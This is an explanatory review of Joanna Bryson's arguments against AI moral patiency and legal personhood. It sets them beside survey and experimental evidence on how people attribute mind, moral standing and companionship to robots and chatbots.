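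This is a good reply to anyone who would deliberately give a machine the capacity for pain, but it does not answer Metzinger, who worries that engineers might do so by accident. Bryson can be agnostic about machine experience and still certain that no existing machine suffers only if suffering requires something beyond experience that engineers can recognize and leave out. In *artificial consciousness emotions dreaming and ethics*, she suggests that this might be the aversion that runs through an animal's whole system when it suffers, which she thinks engineers probably cannot build. She is willing to say that some robots are conscious, in the same sense that some have feet, but denies that this makes them irreplaceable or able to suffer. In 2018, she wrote that if someone did show that useful AI required pain or social striving, people should stop and decide how much moral status to allow.

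### Companions and legal persons, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Bryson's case for treating AI as a creative tool rested on accountability. In *Generative AI use and human agency*, Bryson (2025) wrote that AI is like art and not like an artist. She argued that because legal penalties do not change AI's behavior, it deserves no more credit or blame than a pencil, and whoever uses it must answer for what they produce.

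Later that year a correspondent seems to have told Bryson that an AI was sentient. In *Sense of sentience*, Bryson (2025) replied that the correspondent was losing individuality by depending too much on a corporate technology. Bryson described what people call "their" AI as a small interface to a giant library, plus a little data about each user. Millions or even billions of other interfaces share the same "mind". In 2011 Bryson and Kime had used libraries to show that people can have duties to things with memories. Here Bryson uses the comparison to argue that there is no separate companion to have duties to.

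In May 2026 Bryson replied to someone working on a technical protocol for recognizing AI persons who had read "Just an Artifact" and "Robots Should Be Slaves". In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) called both papers early work that she and her colleagues had since developed much better. She wrote that nobody can build an artifact that is a human's peer, so making any artifact a legal person would "break justice and democracy". Her position here goes beyond the 2018 article, which held that societies could make machines moral agents but should not.

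In the slides for her lecture *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson describes responsibility as something that peers assign to each other. She sorts possible members of a legal system by whether they can follow the law and whether they are unique and vulnerable. Most humans meet both criteria, so they have rights and obligations. Animals cannot follow human law but are unique and vulnerable, so they are owed welfare. An intelligent legal program might follow the law perfectly, but she groups it with shell companies, which exist largely on paper and have little to lose. In a 2017 article with two law professors, Bryson had opposed the European Parliament's suggestion that AI should sometimes be legally responsible for itself. She has since called an AI legal person "the ultimate shell company", because punishing it would deter nobody.

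The slides also group "badly designed AI", such as AI with no autosave, with animals. Because the test is uniqueness and vulnerability, an engineer could create something that is owed welfare by forgetting to back it up. This is a strange result, since lacking a backup does not make a program able to suffer.

In 2011, Bryson and Kime argued that machines are replaceable because they can be copied, which allows people to put humans first. In her May 2026 letter, Bryson also raised a political concern about copying. She warned that if a society gives responsibility to anything that can be manufactured and quickly copied, it will become "just a vector of power for capital". Foundation models, the very large trained systems behind chatbots, are harder to reproduce, and she regards them as corporate infrastructure.

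Bryson keeps only part of the early explanation in these statements. In her slides, she still blames a human tendency to see machines as people, and repeats her 2022 warning that "even expert engineers can fool themselves" into seeing a chatbot as a moral patient. That warning casts doubt on the hope that direct experience of AI would cure over-identification. But she no longer traces the tendency to a belief that language and reason are the essence of humanity. She puts more weight on the companies that exploit the tendency, a point that appeared in the 2011 paper only as a suspicion about people who profit from the status quo.

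In her letter on sentience, Bryson also explains the likeness differently. She compares a chatbot to a magic mirror that mixes the user's reflection with an average of some society's culture and whatever limits the company has chosen. On this account, users are right to see something of themselves in the machine, because the company built it from human writing and adjusted it to them. According to the abstract of a talk for September 25, 2026, on Max Planck Law's *How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty* page, AI systems express "capital and existing human culture, not personality".

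## What experiments and surveys show about the explanation, 2017 to 2026

Bryson and Kime report no data. Their explanation of why people identify with machines nevertheless contains three claims that researchers can test:

1. People credit machines with more mind or moral standing than the machines have.
2. Likeness in language and reason is what makes them do so.
3. Experience of real AI corrects the mistake.

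### How much mind people see in machines

Researchers can't show that people overrate a machine's mind without knowing how much of a mind it has. Expert opinion is the nearest thing to a standard for consciousness. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) reports that most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious, so people who call one conscious go beyond the evidence, though they might still turn out to be right. It is harder to show that people overrate a machine's moral standing, because on Bryson's later view societies decide who has moral standing, so there is no independent fact for the public to get wrong.

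The widest comparison comes from Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. They asked 975 people in the United States, representative of the population by age, sex and ethnicity, to rate 14 AIs and 12 other entities, including a rock, a river, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each, and answered eight questions on scales from 0 to 100. Two questions measured each of four things:

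| | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental agency (planning, self-control) | Jennie, a robot puppy: 21.9 | Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy: 39.4 | 93.7 |
| Experience (pain, pleasure) | Roomba, a vacuum cleaner: 4.9 | Jennie: 16.9 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency (wrongness of its harming someone, responsibility) | Roomba: 23.2 | Tesla's Full Self-Driving car: 54.6 | 94.3 |
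| Moral patiency (wrongness of harming it, moral concern) | Roomba: 18.4 | Jennie: 35.9 | 95.4 |

Participants generally rated the AIs' moral standing higher than their mental capacities. They thought ChatGPT was about as able to feel pleasure and pain as a rock, and rated every AI much lower than an ant in moral patiency. But they rated the Tesla about as high as a chimpanzee in moral agency. On the whole, they did not think the machines had feelings, though they were fairly ready to hold a car responsible for an accident. Ladak and colleagues suggest that when nobody can tell who is at fault, people may blame whatever was closest to the harm. That would explain why people see a machine as a moral agent even if they don't identify with it.

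The gap between moral standing and mental capacity may not reflect over-identification. In the same study, participants thought a river had almost no capacity to feel but still gave it high moral patiency, presumably without taking it to be like themselves. The scales also measure different things, so a score of 36 for moral patiency is not strictly higher than a 17 for experience.

Surveys differ on how many people think AI is conscious, probably in large part because their questions differ. In a nationally representative American survey that Ladak and colleagues cite, 10% of people believed ChatGPT was sentient and 20% believed that at least some existing AI was. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes a survey in which most American participants attributed at least some subjective experience to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Someone who rates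 a chatbot's consciousness at 5 out of 100 has attributed some to it, but would probably say no if asked whether it is sentient.

People may also answer differently about how a machine seems and what it is, since a person can find a chatbot lifelike while firmly believing it is not conscious. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) therefore asked participants both how conscious AI assistants seem in conversation and whether they actually are conscious. Bryson and Kime do not explain whether merely finding a machine lifelike would count as over-identification.

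Bryson and Kime also assumed that people who overrate a machine's abilities also care too much about it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, participants credited a language model with traits such as memory more often than with feelings such as happiness. Those who saw more intelligence in the model were much more likely to take its advice, while those who saw more feeling in it were slightly less likely to. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the people most inclined to pity a chatbot are not those most inclined to trust it.

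### Whether language and reason are the cause

People's attachment to pet rocks and plush toys suggests that language and reason are not the sole cause, but it is not conclusive. Someone may treasure an old teddy bear because of who gave it to them, without seeing the bear as like themselves. People might also feel more affection for a talking bear than for a silent one.

Jennie, a robot puppy, is better evidence because most participants had presumably never owned one. They read that it responds to touch and sound with realistic movements, facial expressions and vocalizations, and they rated it above ChatGPT on both experience and moral patiency. The four AIs rated highest on moral patiency all had bodies. Cicero, which plans ahead and negotiates in words, scored highest of the AIs on mental agency, but only the Roomba and a program that plays chess and Go scored lower on moral agency.

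Infants are another difficulty for the theory that people over-identify with machines because of cultural ideas about humanity. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, wrote that this over-identification begins at six months of age, so culture cannot be the cause or an easy cure. They cite an experiment in which infants attributed goals to a moving humanoid robot. Attributing a goal to something is very different from identifying with it, but infants are too young to have learned cultural ideas about humanity.

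Ladak, Harris and Anthis tested the causes more directly in *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*. They gave 1,163 people descriptions of imaginary machines that varied at random on 11 features, and asked how wrong it would be to harm each one. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could separate their effects, such as that of a humanlike body from that of showing emotion. All 11 features affected how wrong people thought the harm would be. Emotion expression and moral judgment had the largest effects, followed by recognizing emotions, cooperating with people and having a humanlike physical body.

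Ladak, Harris and Anthis interpret this using two ideas of humanness that the psychologist Nick Haslam and colleagues distinguished. One covers traits that seem to set people apart from animals, such as language and higher-order thought. The other covers traits that seem fundamental to being human even though animals may share them, such as emotion and warmth. Bryson and Kime's theory requires people to care most about the traits that set them apart from animals. In the experiment, both kinds of trait increased moral concern, but emotion and warmth increased it more. The result counts only partly against Bryson and Kime, since moral judgment is arguably a form of reasoning.

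Language could still matter a great deal because chatbots express emotion through it. According to *AI models as consciousness attributors*, an earlier survey found that people's impression of consciousness in a chatbot's dialogue depended more on whether the chatbot reflected on itself and expressed emotion than on how much it seemed to know. The same cue made some people more likely to see consciousness and others less likely. *The Embodied Hijack* describes a review which found that users attributed beliefs and goals to systems they acknowledged had none, most reliably when the system produced language and responded to their actions.

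How a company introduces a system also affects how people perceive it. People attribute different mental capacities to large language models when the models are presented as companions (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2025). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an older experiment in which people found a chatbot with a human name, informal language and a conversational manner more humanlike than a machine-like version. The experiment could not separate the effect of the name from that of the manner.

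Reason has a stronger claim to explain why people treat machines as moral agents. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, recruited 719 British people and kept the valid responses of 625. They described a character called Alice either as a human or as one of four machines, which differed in whether they could plan and act and whether they could feel. Participants then judged Alice in nine situations, such as giving female employees lower raises than equally good male ones. The researchers modeled how wrong an action seemed (W) from how harmful (H) and how intentional (I) it seemed:

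W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI

The analysis also allowed for differences between participants. With ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of extra harm on judged wrongness was 0.334 + 0.158I for machines and 0.204 + 0.226I for the human, where I is the rating of intention. Participants therefore gave harm more weight when judging machines than when judging the human, especially when the harm seemed unintended. When a machine was described as able to plan and act, participants gave more weight to its intention, which was closer to how they judged the human. Describing a machine as having feelings did not have this effect.

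Together with the experiment on imaginary machines, this suggests that Bryson and Kime looked for a single cause when there are at least two. Apparent planning and self-control lead people to judge a machine to be an agent, while apparent emotion does more to make them want to protect it.

### Three rival explanations

Psychologists had published other explanations before 2011, none of which Bryson and Kime cite. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed that people perceive minds along two dimensions, agency and experience, and Kurt Gray and Wegner developed the theory further. According to the theory, people hold something responsible mainly because it seems able to plan and act, and protect it mainly because it seems able to feel. The theory fits Zhang's results well, and it also fits the case of the robot puppy. It does not easily explain why a humanlike body raised moral concern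 when the researchers held the other features constant.

Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to nonhuman things. People do this more when they lack human company, when they want to explain or predict what a thing does, and when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, for instance because the thing has a humanlike shape. On this account, a lonely person could become attached to a toy or a rock.

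Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people respond to computers socially, for example by being polite to them, without believing that computers are people. If Reeves and Nass are right, correcting people's beliefs about a machine may not change how they treat it. Epley's theory gives more reason for hope, because it suggests that people with a good mechanical explanation of a machine have less need to explain it in human terms.

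### Portraits, robots and understanding

Bryson and Kime's remedy, the "empirical experience of AI", covers both using a system and understanding how it works. Their proposal that pupils build AI "portraits" of themselves is about understanding, because a pupil who has programmed a portrait to say that it likes football knows why it says so. In 1998 they imagined that a portrait might claim to like the same things as the pupil and play with portraits of the pupil's friends, but its behavior would remain under human control. In 2011 they added that pupils would learn why a person needs several conflicting goals, and would see some of the subtle ways in which computers fail to pass for human.

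The 2011 paper also recommends "responsibly-advertised domestic robotics", but someone can own a household robot or use a chatbot for years without learning how it works. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* includes understanding how a system produces its outputs in its definition of AI literacy, and warns against reducing literacy to skill in operating the product.

Wortham and colleagues tested the effect of giving people a little understanding of a robot. Their robot, R5, was a cheap tracked vehicle that searched a pen for humans. It had six priorities, such as avoiding obstacles, protecting its motors and shutting down for a while to save its battery. A live display showed the priorities as a diagram and highlighted whichever was active. The display was a form of transparency, which the UK Principles of Robotics had called for.

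In the online study, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and 23 of them saw a version that included the display. In a second study, 55 adults watched the robot itself at a science center in Bristol, where the researchers switched the display on and off over three days. Participants in both studies explained in their own words what the robot was doing and why. For the video study, one researcher scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

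| | Video, no display | Video with display | Direct, no display | Direct with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Accuracy (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Share who said it was thinking | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Rated intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |
| Share who said they understood its objective | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The display clearly improved accuracy in both studies. (The paper also gives the direct-observation score as out of six, but that score included a question left out of the video score, so its maximum would be eight.) Many people, including some with science degrees, still misunderstood the robot. One thought it might be about to throw something into a bucket.

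Wortham and colleagues expected people who understood the robot better to describe it in less humanlike terms. The opposite happened in the video study, where 15 of the 23 viewers who saw the display said the robot was thinking, compared with 8 of the 22 who did not see it. That difference only just reached statistical significance, and one different answer could have changed that. In the direct study, the difference was smaller and not significant. Ratings of the robot's intelligence did not change significantly in either study. The researchers suspect that participants assumed moving around a room was easy and were surprised by how many steps it took.

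This is good evidence that a simple display helps people understand a robot, but no evidence that understanding it makes them see less of a mind in it. It also does not refute Bryson and Kime, because the participants watched for only a few minutes, built nothing, and were never asked whether the robot was conscious or whether they owed it anything. "Thinking" may be a fair word for what a machine does when it keeps choosing between six priorities, in which case the participants who used the word were not over-identifying with the robot.

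The remedy may work better for changing how people assign responsibility. Wortham and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave a more transparent robot less credit and blame, and gave the humans involved more. But another earlier study, reported by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, adds to the discouraging evidence on mind perception. People attributed slightly more mind to an artificial entity when they knew about its program. Neither study tested a course in AI literacy, so a term spent building portraits might still lead people to attribute less mind to machines, even though a few minutes of information did not.

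### What using chatbots does

*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes a survey in which participants more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to language models. Ladak and colleagues found that each additional point on their familiarity scale was associated with participants attributing about 1.8 points more moral patiency to AIs, out of 100, but they found no significant link with moral agency. The scale combined how often people used AI or robots with how often they read or watched material about them, including fiction, so a science-fiction fan could score high with little experience of real systems.

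Both results are correlations. Using chatbots may lead people to attribute more mental capacities to them, but people who already do so may also use chatbots more. Experiments can separate these possibilities, and Ladak and colleagues cite one before-and-after comparison in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both mental agency and experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts. Bryson and Kime expected the opposite, although three replies are hardly enough to teach anyone a system's weaknesses.

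In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then gave 110 of them a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, these people saw it in much the same way as they saw their own companions, so longer use did not obviously make it seem less like a companion. Since all of them already used companions, the result may not apply to people who have never wanted one.

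One reason people learn so little from using AI may be that they ask the machine about itself. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), passers-by read a description of an AI companion as either having a mind or being mindless, then spent 15 minutes with it. Some asked it whether it had a mind or thought of itself as alive. A chatbot will answer such questions fluently whatever the truth is, so more conversation does not necessarily provide more evidence. Technical knowledge does not always help either. In 2022, a Google engineer decided that the company's LaMDA model was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and its own awareness.

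Bryson and Kime also hoped that experience of AI would change how people see themselves, and there is some evidence that it does. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, one study found that exposure to language models changed which qualities people considered uniquely human. If people stop treating language and reason as the essence of humanity, one supposed cause of over-identification should weaken, though they may still feel sympathy for a machine that seems sad.

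### Young people and artificial companions

Bryson and Kime expected future children to tell an artificial companion from a friend as easily as they would a painted portrait. Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital have since surveyed 15,925 young people in 16 countries, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper article. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that they were aged 15 to 22, that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that 68% had asked it for advice.

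Most young users do not seem to confuse AI companions with human friends. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, and respondents considered those friendships their strongest. In most countries, young people most often rated their AI companionship as medium in quality, although almost half of users in Australia rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland. Gallup warned against comparing these ratings directly with those for human friends, because young people may expect different things from each.

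The survey does not settle the prediction, because it covered how young people use and rate AI, not whether they can tell it from a person, and its respondents were older than the children Bryson and Kime had in mind. But the comparison with a portrait now looks wrong in another way. A teenager can know that a chatbot is a machine and still go to it for company, whereas few people would know how to rate their companionship with a painting.

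Young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Epley's theory would predict this if lonely people look for company in machines. But Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both the loneliness and the AI use.
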